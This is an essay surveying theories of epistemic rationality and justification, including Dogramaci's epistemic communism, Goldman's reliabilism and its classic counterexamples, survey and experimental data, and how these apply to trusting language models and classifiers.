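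When we call a belief irrational, we are criticizing the rule the person followed in forming it, not the single belief. If we talk a gambler out of believing that his luck is due to turn, and he believes it again during his next losing streak, we make the same criticism again. The same belief can also be irrational in one person and rational in another. A man who rejects global warming may be irrational, while his young child, who agrees with him but has heard only his side, is not.

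Dogramaci then adapts two claims from R. M. Hare's theory of moral language. People tend to approve of the rules they follow, and their approval and disapproval tend to make others follow those rules too. Since everyone puts this pressure on everyone else, the community moves towards a shared set of rules. Dogramaci allows that this pressure may not be the only cause of people reasoning alike, and that evolution may have supplied many of the rules. Criticism would still help people stick to them, particularly since we notice other people's biases more easily than our own.

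Calling a rule "unreliable" does this job just as well when the rule is something like believing what a certain newspaper prints, because evidence about the newspaper can change a reader's mind. But our basic rules determine what we make of evidence, so Dogramaci thinks that changing them takes a "more brutish kind of force", such as the sting of disapproval. One such rule governs how we trade off speed against caution in drawing conclusions. Someone who infers a conspiracy from a few odd facts is too quick, and someone who still doubts global warming is too slow. Carnap's λ, from the first section, represents a choice of this kind. A thinker can't learn which λ to start with by drawing more black balls, but other people's scorn may discourage an extreme one.

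### How shared rules make testimony useful

Carnap's formula also shows why a speaker's rules matter to a listener. Suppose a listener's friend has been drawing balls from an urn and reports a credence of 11/12 that the next one will be black. If her λ is 2, she must have seen something like ten black balls in ten draws. If her λ is 0.2, she would report the same credence after a single black ball. If the listener's own λ is 2, his credence after one black ball would be only 2/3. So he can safely adopt his friend's credence if he knows they share a λ, but not if he has no idea what hers is.

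People who reason by the same rules can therefore act as what Dogramaci calls epistemic surrogates for one another. I can adopt your conclusion without having your evidence, because I would have drawn the same conclusion from it. This works even if you have forgotten the evidence. We can also divide up the reasoning, with some people coming up with hypotheses and others working through long deductions.

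Dogramaci illustrates one of the arrangement's limits with the 2008 US primaries. Early polls favoured Hillary Clinton, suggesting that the Democrats would nominate a woman, and later polls favoured Barack Obama, suggesting that they would nominate a black candidate. Someone who kept only those two conclusions might infer that the Democrats would nominate a black woman, which the polls taken together did not support. So it is still worth keeping some of the evidence.

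This account explains the verdicts on Norman and Dupe. We could learn to trust Norman, but someone would first have to check his visions against independent information about the same subject. A community that had to check everyone this way would get very little done. Encouraging everyone to use the same rules takes less effort, and Norman's rule isn't one of them. We can still tell him that his visions have been right so far, and he can then rely on them by the ordinary rule of trusting whatever has a good record. Dupe already follows the right rules, so criticizing him would correct nothing. He needs to find out that his evidence is misleading.

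Sharing rules does not make them reliable. A community of gamblers who all expected their luck to turn would be perfectly coordinated, but they would pass mistakes on to one another. Dogramaci accepts this, and takes for granted that each of us can somehow rationally believe our own rules to be reliable, since otherwise we would have to be sceptics about everything. Epistemic communism therefore leaves the problem of the priors unsolved, because it explains how trust spreads from one person to another but not what entitles anyone to trust their own rules in the first place.

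In *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2013) argues that we seldom need the word "rational" when we are alone and deciding what to think. This is a reply to the natural objection that we also use the word in private. Someone wondering whether there is alien life asks what telescopes and radio signals have shown and whether such data are a reliable guide, but doesn't normally go on to ask whether it would be rational to believe in aliens. There are exceptions, such as a juror who has to decide whether a doubt is reasonable.

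### Do the approved rules have anything in common?

The later paper also argues, more radically, that nothing explains why the rational rules are rational. Its main example is Peirce's Law, the logical truth ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". If p is true, the whole statement is true because its last part is true. If p is false, "p → q" is true, so "(p → q) → p" is false, and a conditional with a false first part counts as true. Someone who believed every instance of the law on sight would always be right, but we would not call those beliefs rational. We do call it rational to infer q from "p" and "if p then q" (modus ponens).

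Logicians have built complete systems of logic that take Peirce's Law as an axiom. A community could model its reasoning on one of them, prove all the theorems we can prove, and trust one another's results just as we do. Its members would apply their word for "rational" to a different list of rules, and the word would be just as useful. Dogramaci concludes that our list is a convention, although one we have by nature, like the waggle dance honeybees use to signal to one another.

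Theories such as reliabilism look for a property that all and only the rational rules have and that explains what is good about them. Dogramaci thinks it very unlikely that each of the many workable lists of rules has such a property. Our list wasn't naturally selected for having one, so it would be a fluke if it did. This argument is about probability, and Dogramaci admits to not defending the premise that most of the lists lack such a property.

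DeWitt, in *Dogramaci's Deflationism About Rationality*, accepts for the sake of argument that "rational" serves to coordinate people, but denies that all the lists of rules would do this equally well. Human beings find modus ponens easy and Peirce's Law baffling, so a list that includes modus ponens suits us better, and the choice isn't arbitrary. Dogramaci had set psychology aside, arguing that a merely psychological property is too shallow to explain why a rule is rational. DeWitt responds with a partly psychological property, that of being the set of rules that actual human beings need for the projects rationality requires of them. If there are such projects, this property seems deep enough. The word "actual" ties the property to our own psychology, so the same set of rules has it in every possible world. Berry similarly ties "justified" to actual human priors.

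DeWitt concedes that this explains only human rationality. Martians with different minds might need different rules, and no single property of the required kind picks out both sets of rules. This is acceptable to a Berry-style sentimentalist but not to anyone who hoped for one standard for all thinkers.

The case for convention, like Berry's argument from proof, is weaker when applied to learning from experience, because some rules for learning lead to the truth far more often than others. Even Dogramaci requires the shared rules to be fairly reliable, and a community that never learned from experience would soon have nothing worth passing on.

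### Free riders and borrowed rules

Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, object that nobody has much reason to do the criticizing. Suppose I spend ten minutes correcting a stranger's reasoning, and the correction eventually saves each of a thousand people one second. The community saves nearly seventeen minutes, but I save only one second. If everyone leaves the work to others, the shared rules will not survive. Tebben and Waterman suggest that critics also benefit because criticizing bad reasoning shows that they know the right rules. Others then value their testimony more and come to them for feedback, bringing information with them.

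Graham, Bachman and colleagues (2015), in *Epistemic Evaluations*, doubt both the problem and the solution. Criticism often takes no effort. If you tell me something absurd, you can probably guess what I think before I say anything. The suggested rewards are also doubtful. We pay expert witnesses, but for methods that most people don't share, and information is hard to sell because the buyer can pass it on to everyone. Attracting strangers' half-formed ideas may be more of a burden than a benefit. Graham and colleagues think it more likely that people criticize to gain influence or status, or because they have absorbed a norm of doing so. Neither side has tried to measure how much criticism a community needs or how much effort it takes.

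Tebben and Waterman's second objection concerns the "brutish" force. Suppose Abigail's disapproval makes Barney give up his basic rules for hers. By Dogramaci's own account, Barney had no reason to change, since reasons can't alter basic rules. Tebben and Waterman infer that Barney is alienated from his new rules, so they give him no reason to believe what he concludes from them, or what Abigail tells him. Graham and colleagues reply that this confuses how Barney got his rules with whether they can give him reasons now. On Dogramaci's view, we may trust the rules we actually have, wherever they came from. The reply defends Dogramaci's consistency, but it depends on the assumption that we may trust our own rules, which a sceptic would question. A reliabilist would ask whether Abigail's rules are any better than the ones Barney gave up. Tebben and Waterman answered Graham and colleagues in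 *The Market for Testimony*, which the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective published later in 2015.

### Communism, sentimentalism and machines

Epistemic communism and epistemic sentimentalism both trace the standard partly to how humans happen to think. Both allow that aliens could speak truly while using a word that sounds like our "rational" for different rules. Dogramaci also agrees with Berry that our word keeps its meaning when we talk about such aliens. On this view, we should keep saying that modus ponens is rational for everyone, partly because a rule without exceptions is easier to enforce.

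Berry and Dogramaci differ over what the standard is. For Berry, acceptable priors share a shallow feature, which is that people find them compelling, perhaps after some correction. Dogramaci starts from the purpose of the word and doubts that any feature explains why the approved rules are rational. This starting point gives Dogramaci's communism a better answer to the charge of parochialism. On this view, we keep the human standard because so many other people use it, and changing it would make their testimony harder to use. That is a reason for a community to keep its rules, but it doesn't make conclusions drawn from them more likely to be true.

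Learned models now give testimony too, so calling a model's conclusion "irrational" might serve the same purpose. Dogramaci says the account wouldn't apply to creatures our evaluations could not influence, but models don't clearly belong in that group. Even if a model is indifferent to people's opinions of it, developers can train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which can change its habits without anyone reasoning with it.

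The harder condition is that listeners must be able to tell that the rules are shared. A rating usually applies to an answer, and very different rules can produce the same answer, as with the friend's 11/12. We assume that another person thinks roughly as we do because they have a similar brain and upbringing. We can't assume this about a neural network, so we lose that easy way of establishing trust and have to check its record, as we would with Norman. Dogramaci's rule of trusting whatever has a good record covers "anyone and anything", including models.

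Checking a model also wastes less effort than checking a clairvoyant. Dogramaci's complaint was about a community that had to vet every speaker separately, whereas thousands of people can consult the same model and share the work of testing it, though a new version may need new tests. The free-rider problem may also matter more for models. Graham and colleagues note that it is not pressing while a community agrees on its rules, but becomes serious when new rules arrive. A user who finds a fault in a model's reasoning has to do the work of reporting it, while most of the benefit goes to other users.

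Calling a model irrational could be useful even if it had no effect on the model. Dogramaci points out that we often criticize people who aren't present to influence whoever is listening. Warning people that a chatbot's reasoning is irrational may similarly stop them from copying it.

### What ordinary people say about strange but reliable beliefs

Both theories rely on claims about how people use words. Experiments can test these claims by showing which cases people apply a word to and how far they agree. If hardly anyone objected to calling Norman's belief justified, for example, Dogramaci would have no puzzle to solve. But experiments can't show which standard ought to govern our beliefs. Even if everyone in a survey approved of the gambler's fallacy, that would not be evidence that it predicts roulette spins.

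Much of the experimental work concerns Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case, in which a man is always right about the temperature without knowing why. In 2008, Swain and colleagues gave about 220 students four short stories and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the man knows the temperature. The average was 2.8 when his story came first, 2.4 when it followed a clear case of knowledge and 3.2 when it followed a lucky guess about a coin. If an unrelated story can change people's answers that much, those answers look like poor evidence for or against reliabilism. Wright found similar effects in 2010, using yes-or-no questions.

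The effect has not replicated well. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to reproduce the result of Swain and colleagues. Three larger experiments followed, with 2,921 online participants in total. These experiments excluded people who had studied philosophy and anyone who had failed to notice that the man is always right.

| Participants and question | Truetemp alone | After a clear case of knowledge | After a lucky guess |
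|---|---|---|---|
| 1,626 people, agreement from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| 740 people, yes or no | 39% yes | 41% yes | 57% yes |
| 555 people, yes or no, nearly Lehrer's own wording | 61% yes | 65% yes | 68% yes |

Order made almost no difference in the first experiment and no significant difference in the third. In the second, the lucky guess raised the share of people who said that the man knows. So did a story about fake barns, which had lowered that share in Wright's study. The researchers suspected that both results were due to chance.

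The column for Truetemp alone matters more to the dispute about justification than the effects of order do. Even if people's answers were stable, they were far from unanimous. In the first two experiments, a falling rock had rewired the man's brain. People leaned towards agreeing that he knows the temperature when they answered on a five-point scale, but only 39 percent said yes when they had to choose between yes and no. In the third, a surgeon had implanted a thermometer, participants were told outright that the process was reliable, and 61 percent said yes. The stories differ in too many ways to tell which detail mattered. Still, neither reliabilists, who need people to say yes, nor critics who think the man obviously doesn't know can claim that nearly everyone agrees with them.

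Dogramaci's argument requires only that the temptation to criticize be widespread, and the results fit that. They fit less well with the idea that mutual pressure has led us to share a set of rules, since people who agree on all the facts about the man still disagree about whether he knows the temperature. The percentages are also only indirect evidence about "justified", because all these experiments asked about knowledge, and someone might say that the man knows the temperature but isn't justified in his belief, or the reverse.

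Other findings of instability have also failed to replicate. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (Knobe, 2020) describes one of them, an important study that seemed to show that more careful thinking changes people's philosophical judgments. Berry suggests that acceptable priors are those we would keep after reflection. If reflection seldom changes people's judgments, that test will remove few of our bad habits, although a few minutes' extra thought in an experiment may be a poor guide to the effect of years of reflection. Dogramaci had cited early reports that verdicts on cases like Norman's vary with culture, and thought that such variation would support the view that rationality is conventional. Attempts to confirm those differences have nearly all failed too. Their failure removes some of Dogramaci's evidence, but it doesn't refute a view on which everybody shares the same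 convention by nature.

### What philosophers say

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2020) reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The question on justification was answered by 950 respondents, who could accept more than one answer (PhilPapers, *Justification*, 2020).

| View of justification | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Reliabilism | 33.6% |
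| Nonreliabilist foundationalism (some beliefs need no support from others, for reasons other than reliability) | 25.2% |
| Coherentism (beliefs are justified by how well they fit together) | 23.7% |
| Infinitism (every reason needs a further reason, without end) | 2.0% |

Another 10.5 percent were undecided, and 2 percent said there is no fact of the matter. Reliabilism is therefore the most popular theory on the list, but about two thirds of the respondents did not choose it. Sentimentalism was not an option, but a sentimentalist might have chosen nonreliabilist foundationalism, since Berry thinks we may start from certain priors without further support. Someone who shares Dogramaci's later view would have had trouble choosing anything, because each answer names the kind of explanatory property that Dogramaci doubts exists.

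In PhilPapers' *Epistemic justification* (2020), 1,621 respondents answered a broader question, about externalism and internalism. Externalists hold that what justifies a belief can lie outside the believer's own perspective, as the reliability of Norman's visions does, and internalists deny this. The survey records 50.5 percent for externalism and 35.7 percent for internalism. Of the 295 reliabilists who took a side, 238 were externalists. But 199 externalists rejected reliabilism, so accepting externalism often does not mean accepting reliabilism. Support for externalism also seems stable, at 42.8 percent in 2009 and 42.9 percent in 2020 in the comparison between the two surveys.

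### Judgments about language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54 percent said that models did not know things at the time and 11 percent said that they did. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 percent saying yes and 31 percent saying no, a difference of about one person in a group of about 38. In both groups, more people thought that a language model could know something in theory (24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists). These answers about what is possible in theory should be less out of date than the answers about the models of 2024.

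Part of the disagreement may be about what knowledge is. Respondents also rated five definitions of it. Knowledge as true belief, with no mention of justification, appealed to 52 percent of the computer scientists, while 49 percent of the philosophers rejected it. The traditional definition, justified true belief, was supported by 57 percent of the computer scientists and 47 percent of the philosophers. The most popular definition overall requires the belief to come from intellectual virtue, roughly a character that aims at the truth, and 62 percent of the philosophers agreed with it. None of the five simply requires a reliable process, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents would judge a model the way a reliabilist does.

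In a small test of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fierro and colleagues show that whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Under a definition that requires beliefs to be consistent with one another, it did not know that platypuses are mammals. Fierro and colleagues also adapt justified true belief to models, counting a belief as justified if people can partly interpret how the model arrived at it, for instance by checking its stated reasoning or tracing the claim to its training data. The model met this definition because, when asked to explain its answer, it listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals. This definition differs from both reliabilism and sentimentalism, because a reason that people can follow may come from an unreliable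 process or from priors they would never accept.

All of these respondents were experts or close to it. Studies of the general public tend to ask about AI systems' mental capacities rather than justification. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that researchers often ask whether AI systems can have intentions, remember things or feel tired, and that people's beliefs about today's language models are still relatively understudied.

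Other experiments measure whether people would act on a model's advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), 100 people without legal training read legal advice from a language model and from lawyers. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice, and a second experiment with 78 people had the same result. In a third, participants could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance. Readers who weren't told the source had no track record to go by, so they had to judge the text itself. Dogramaci's account suggests why this might be risky. Among people, advice that sounds like our own reasoning usually comes from someone who reasons as we do, but a model can learn to produce such advice whatever rules it follows.

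## Thought experiments for and against reliability

About a third of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured reliabilism, and people in the Truetemp experiments were divided over one of the cases that seem to refute it. Most of the debate about reliabilism concerns such imaginary cases. Some of them work only against a careless version of the theory, so this section starts with its founder's version.

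### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, wanted to explain why we ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, not to propose better standards. The explanation had to avoid epistemic terms such as "knows", "has good grounds" and "justified" itself. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* points out, if we say that a belief is justified when there are good reasons for it, we still have to say what makes a reason good. Goldman modeled his explanation on utilitarianism, which says that an action is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. Whether or not utilitarianism is true, it explains "right" without using other moral words.

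Many older theories ignored how a person came to hold a belief. Some said that a belief is justified if it could not be false. Goldman imagines Humperdink, who has studied logic with Elmer Fraud. Fraud taught him that any "or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement and believes it because it is so long. Its seventh part is "I exist", so his belief can't be false. But the belief clearly isn't justified, since he hasn't noticed that "I exist" implies the whole statement.

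Some beliefs are unjustified because of how they were formed. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Reliability also seems to explain why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief about what it is than someone who glimpses it from far away, and beliefs based on distant glimpses are more often wrong.

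Goldman defines a process as a general way of turning inputs into beliefs. Perception takes no beliefs as inputs. Reasoning and memory do, and even perfect reasoning may lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore requires only that they be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that enough of their conclusions are true when their inputs are true. The theory has two rules:

1. A belief is justified if it results immediately from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs.
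2. A belief is justified if it results immediately from a conditionally reliable process that takes beliefs as inputs, provided that those beliefs are themselves justified.

On Goldman's view, a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a heron, infers that the marsh has fish in it, and still believes this ten years later, when she has forgotten the heron. Perception justified her belief about the heron, and inference and memory passed that justification on to her belief about the fish. She couldn't now defend that belief, but for Goldman its history justifies it.

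Goldman leaves it vague how reliable a process must be, since the ordinary notion of justification is vague too. In a note to the paper, he acknowledges that the risk of error accumulates over a chain of steps. If a perception and six inferences are each 90 percent reliable, every step is justified under his rules, but the chance that all seven go right is only 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Goldman replies that our ordinary notion took shape before anyone had noticed this problem.

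### A conditional answer to the sceptic

According to Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, one attraction of reliabilism is that it links justification to truth. We want true beliefs, and reliabilism holds that justified beliefs are those we form by methods that tend to produce true ones. The main rival, evidentialism, holds that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. But evidentialists must then explain what support is, and if they define it using the believer's own priors, they face the problem of the priors again.

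The theory also gives a simple answer to sceptics. Your belief that you are sitting in a chair comes from sight and touch. If those senses are in fact reliable, the belief is justified, even if you can't prove that no demon is deceiving you. A natural objection is that this assumes what the sceptic doubts. Beddor replies that the sceptic made a very strong claim, that we could not be justified even if the world were exactly as we suppose. Reliabilism shows how we could be. We could even be justified in believing that our senses are reliable, since that belief also comes from a process, which draws on memories of how accurate our senses have been.

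The answer also works for Berry's pea soup. If the unseen world is much like the part we have seen, our habit of assuming so is reliable and we are justified in believing in Mount Everest, but if it is soup, our belief is unjustified. On the simple version of Berry's account, our confidence is reasonable in either world, while the reliabilist can say only that it is reasonable if we are lucky. People in the soup world would have the same experiences as we do and draw the same conclusions, but the reliabilist must call their beliefs unjustified.

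### The demon's victims

Cohen's story of Dupe, whose experiences come from a demon, raises an objection to process reliabilism known as the new evil demon problem. In Beddor's version, the demon deceives Renée and everyone else in her world. When she seems to pick up her coffee cup, there is no cup. Perception in her world is unreliable, so by the reliability standard her belief in the cup is unjustified. But she is doing just what we do when we see a cup, and most people feel that if we are justified, so is she. Reliability therefore seems unnecessary for justification.

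Some reliabilists accept that Renée is unjustified and say we have mistaken blamelessness for justification. A driver whose speedometer has just failed may be doing 61 in a 60 zone while the dial shows 59. He is speeding, but nobody would blame him. Perhaps Renée has likewise broken a rule of belief but has a perfect excuse. Beddor asks what she should have believed instead. It would be odd for her to believe that there is no cup, or to have no opinion, when she seems to be drinking from it. So there seems to be nothing she should have done differently, whereas the driver should have been going more slowly.

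Jack Lyons, another reliabilist, suggests that we are noticing the quality of her reasoning, which would lead to the truth if her premises were true. His account gives her no credit for believing in the cup, since she didn't infer that the cup is there. It also gives credit too easily. Beddor's Ken believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art, and infers that both are true. His inference is conditionally reliable, but his conclusion is no more reasonable than his premises.

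The other replies change the situations in which we count a process's successes. One reply counts them in the world of whoever is making the judgement. Perception is reliable in our world, so we speak truly when we call Renée justified. But the demon could say, just as truly, that *our* perceptual beliefs are unjustified, because perception is unreliable in his world.

Another option is to count successes only in normal conditions. In a 1986 book, Goldman proposed that the normal worlds are those that fit our general beliefs about what the world is like. Critics objected that those beliefs may be unjustified, or may contradict one another, in which case no world would be normal. Later writers define normal conditions as those in which a process can perform its function. The heart's function is to pump blood because that is why animals have hearts, and by the same reasoning the function of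 sight is to represent the things around us. If the demon kidnapped Renée from a world like ours, her sight still has that function, and it would be reliable in conditions that allowed it to work. But if her ancestors had always lived under the demon, their sight never represented anything and can't have acquired this function, so her beliefs would be unjustified. This is hard to accept if we thought her justified because of how she responds to her experience, since her ancestry makes no difference to that.

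### Wishes that come true

Goldman raised the opposite case in the 1979 paper. A benevolent demon sees to it that whatever people believe through wishful thinking usually comes true. Wishful thinking is reliable in that world, so the theory implies that it justifies beliefs there. (If people noticed how often their wishes came true and relied on that record, they would be reasoning as we do. The puzzle concerns people who simply believe what they want to be true.)

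Goldman was unsure and offered several replies. We might accept that these beliefs are justified. We might ignore environments that somebody has arranged to fit or frustrate people's beliefs, which would exclude Renée's demon too. Or we might judge a process by its reliability in our own world, wherever the believer lives. This reply also covers both demons, since perception is reliable here and wishful thinking isn't.

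Goldman credits Mark Kaplan with an objection. For all we know, our own world contains a benevolent demon who has done nothing so far but will start making wishful beliefs come true tomorrow. Wishful thinking would then be reliable here in the long run, yet we would still not want to call it a source of justified beliefs. Goldman responded by asking instead why we *count* beliefs as justified. He answered that we do so because we believe the processes behind them are reliable, and that this belief can explain our judgements even if it is false.

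This reply became a theory called approved-list reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory holds that people first sort belief-forming processes into lists of good and bad ones by their apparent track records. They then judge particular beliefs, including those in philosophers' stories, by checking which list the process is on. Perception is on the approved list, so we approve of Renée even after hearing that perception fails her. Wishful thinking stays on the bad list even when a demon makes it work. The theory predicts our verdicts well, but that doesn't show that they are correct. A society that approved of wishful thinking would call wishful beliefs justified, and we would still want to know whether it was right.

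### Clairvoyants and secret implants

Two thought experiments suggest that a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief. In BonJour's, a clairvoyant named Norman has a hunch that the US president is in New York and believes it, though he has never checked whether such hunches are accurate. BonJour argues that Norman is unjustified whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason to, so that belief can't support his belief about the president. If he doesn't, then as far as he knows he has no way of telling where the president is, and he should drop the idea. In Lehrer's, a surgeon has secretly implanted a thermometer in a man called Truetemp. It leads him to believe, correctly, that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he never checks.

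Judging reliability by normal conditions helps reliabilism more with Norman than with Truetemp. Most of us believe that clairvoyance doesn't work, so it fails in worlds that fit our general beliefs. But few people have any beliefs about brain implants that measure temperature, and this implant works as its designer intended.

Lyons proposes that a belief not based on reasoning is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a mixture of learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's implant did not develop this way. To support the proposal, Lyons describes Nyrmoon, an unreflective alien whose species evolved clairvoyance as an ordinary sense, and whose beliefs seem justified. Graham (2014) agrees that the origin of a capacity is the key to the case, but thinks Lyons puts too much weight on the architecture of the mind. Beddor tests the proposal on Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon,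 who was born without the sense but gained an even more reliable one from radioactive waste an hour after her birth. Lyons would have to say that only Nyrmoon's beliefs are justified, but it is hard to see why the accident should make Noramoon's beliefs unjustified.

A better reply is that Norman does have evidence against his being clairvoyant. Goldman argued in 1986 that if Norman had such a power, he would surely have noticed by now that he kept forming unexplained beliefs that proved correct. He has noticed nothing like that, so he should conclude that he isn't clairvoyant and distrust the hunch. Truetemp similarly knows that people can't sense the temperature to a tenth of a degree. Beddor supports this reply with the case of Baby Norman, who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby hasn't lived long enough to have evidence against his power, and his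 belief does seem better justified than the adult's.

Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's premise depends on a highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility. Goldman had already noted that if justified believers always needed some view about where their beliefs came from, animals and young children would have no justified beliefs.

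### Can reliability explain counterevidence?

If Norman is unjustified because he ignores his evidence, the reliabilist has to explain what ignoring evidence means without using epistemic terms. Goldman had tried to do this in 1979 with the case of Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that time are not real. Jones has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing his memories, which happen to be accurate. To explain why he is unjustified, Goldman added the condition that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief if he had used it as well. Jones fails this condition because he could have concluded from what his parents said that his memories were not real.

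Beddor gives two counterexamples to Goldman's condition. In the first, Dina sees a sculpture that looks red. Steph, who works at the museum, tells her that it is a white sculpture under red lights, but a moment later the curator says that Steph is thinking of another exhibit. Dina is surely justified again in believing that the sculpture is red. But Steph is generally trustworthy, so believing her is still a reliable process available to Dina, and using it would change Dina's mind. Under Goldman's condition, Dina's belief therefore remains unjustified. In the second, Harry sees a tree in good light. He also has an unusual talent for predicting what Peter Unger, a sceptic in 1975, would advise anyone to believe, and he admires Unger so much that he would follow the advice. Harry therefore has a reliable process available that would make him stop believing that there is a tree, but this hardly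 makes his belief unjustified.

The obvious repair is to count only processes that the believer *should* have used. But that "should" is an epistemic term, so the theory would no longer explain justification in non-epistemic terms, as Goldman wanted. This problem seems more serious than the Norman case, because the best reply to that case depends on solving this one. Beddor prefers to combine reliabilism with evidentialism and to explain evidential support by reliability. That requires a way of scoring priors, which the next section discusses.

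### Bad beliefs with good effects

Some critics say that anyone who values true belief must approve of an unjustified belief that leads to many true ones. Suppose a student believes, against all the evidence, that she is a genius. This encourages her to study, and she learns a thousand facts. If truth is the goal, her belief that she is a genius seems well worth having.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2020), in *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism*, show that the objection doesn't apply to reliabilism. Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, and judge that process only by the beliefs it produces directly. When you find a book on a shelf by looking for it, the reliability of your eyesight doesn't depend on what you later learn from the book. The student formed her belief by ignoring evidence, which is an unreliable process, so the belief is unjustified no matter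 what it leads to.

But Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn think this defence creates a new problem. Many people form their views on climate change by adopting whatever their political side believes. This process is generally unreliable, because the sides contradict each other. Yet research on science communication suggests that presenting the facts in a way that suits deniers' values, or through experts they see as their own, can bring them closer to the truth, and this may be the only practical way to do it. A reliabilist who wants the public to have more true beliefs would then recommend beliefs that, according to reliabilism, people shouldn't hold. If justification matters only as a means to truth, it is odd to let it keep people from true beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn conclude that people who care about truth should give up reliabilism for a kind of epistemic utilitarianism, which simply promotes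 true belief.

Dogramaci's account of testimony suggests a reply. It is useful to know whose beliefs we can safely adopt, and we could not learn this from a label that tracked all of a belief's distant effects. Someone who is right about the climate out of party loyalty may well be wrong about the next issue. So we have a reason to call the belief unjustified even when we are glad people hold it, though that reason now depends on the needs of listeners as well as the value of truth to the believer.

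### One belief, many processes

All these arguments assume that we can say which process produced a belief. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists have no principled way to do this. Smith, who is good at identifying trees, looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to countless types. Suppose that Smith is right 98 percent of the time when she relies on her eyes, 90 percent when she names the species of a tree, 99 percent when she recognizes a maple leaf, and 30 percent when she names a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually a wall but today is a pane of glass. If justification requires a 95 percent success rate, two of these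 descriptions make her belief justified and two make it unjustified.

If we choose a description of Smith's belief-forming process because it fits our existing conviction that he is justified, reliabilism doesn't explain why he is justified. Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the process type, one that gives sensible verdicts without relying on another theory of justification. A reliabilist who recognized only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would in effect be an evidentialist.

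The same problem arises for beliefs that people get from machines. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) observes that someone who believes a model's outputs has a chance of being right equal to the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. The difficulty is in the word "relevant". Imagine a classifier that looks for fractures in X-ray images, with these results on 1,000 of them:

| Images | Number | Correct | Success rate |
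|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| From new scanners | 900 | 880 | 98% |
| From old scanners | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| From old scanners, sharp | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| From old scanners, blurred | 60 | 34 | 57% |

A nurse believes a classifier's answer for a sharp image from an old scanner. The classifier is right 95 percent of the time overall, 70 percent of the time on images from old scanners, and 90 percent of the time on sharp images from old scanners. If justification requires 80 percent reliability, her belief is justified under the first description, unjustified under the second, and justified again under the third. The narrowest description covers only this image, so its success rate is either 0 or 100 percent.

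Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A forecaster who gives every answer a 95 percent chance of being correct is well calibrated, because 95 percent of those answers are correct. A forecaster who says 98 percent for new scanners and 70 percent for old ones is also well calibrated. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things we construct, and argues that the reference class problem is not a real problem. It remains a problem for reliabilists, because they want to say whether the nurse's belief is justified, and the two well-calibrated forecasts lead to different answers.

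### Attempts to pick the right process

Goldman first relied on common sense to classify belief-forming processes, since nobody would say that Smith formed her belief by "seeing on a Tuesday". Psychological experiments give this some support. Beddor describes a study by Martin Jönsson, who showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a second experiment, people gave higher justification ratings to the beliefs of characters whose processes they rated as more reliable. People seem to sort processes in similar ways, but their categories are broad. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance can justify a belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

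Conee and Feldman argue that psychology will not single out one process as the one really at work, because Smith's belief belongs to several real psychological types. They compare it to a pot of water boiling at sea level, which is an instance of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling. All three are real physical types.

Choosing the narrowest type, which includes every feature that helped to cause the belief, gives a single answer, but often the wrong one. Suppose Jones is convinced that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly that look, this process never fails, so the rule makes Jones as justified as a botanist. A process that leads only to belief in one mathematical truth can't lead to a false belief, so the rule also makes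 every such belief perfectly justified, including the one Berry reached in a single leap to Fermat's Last Theorem.

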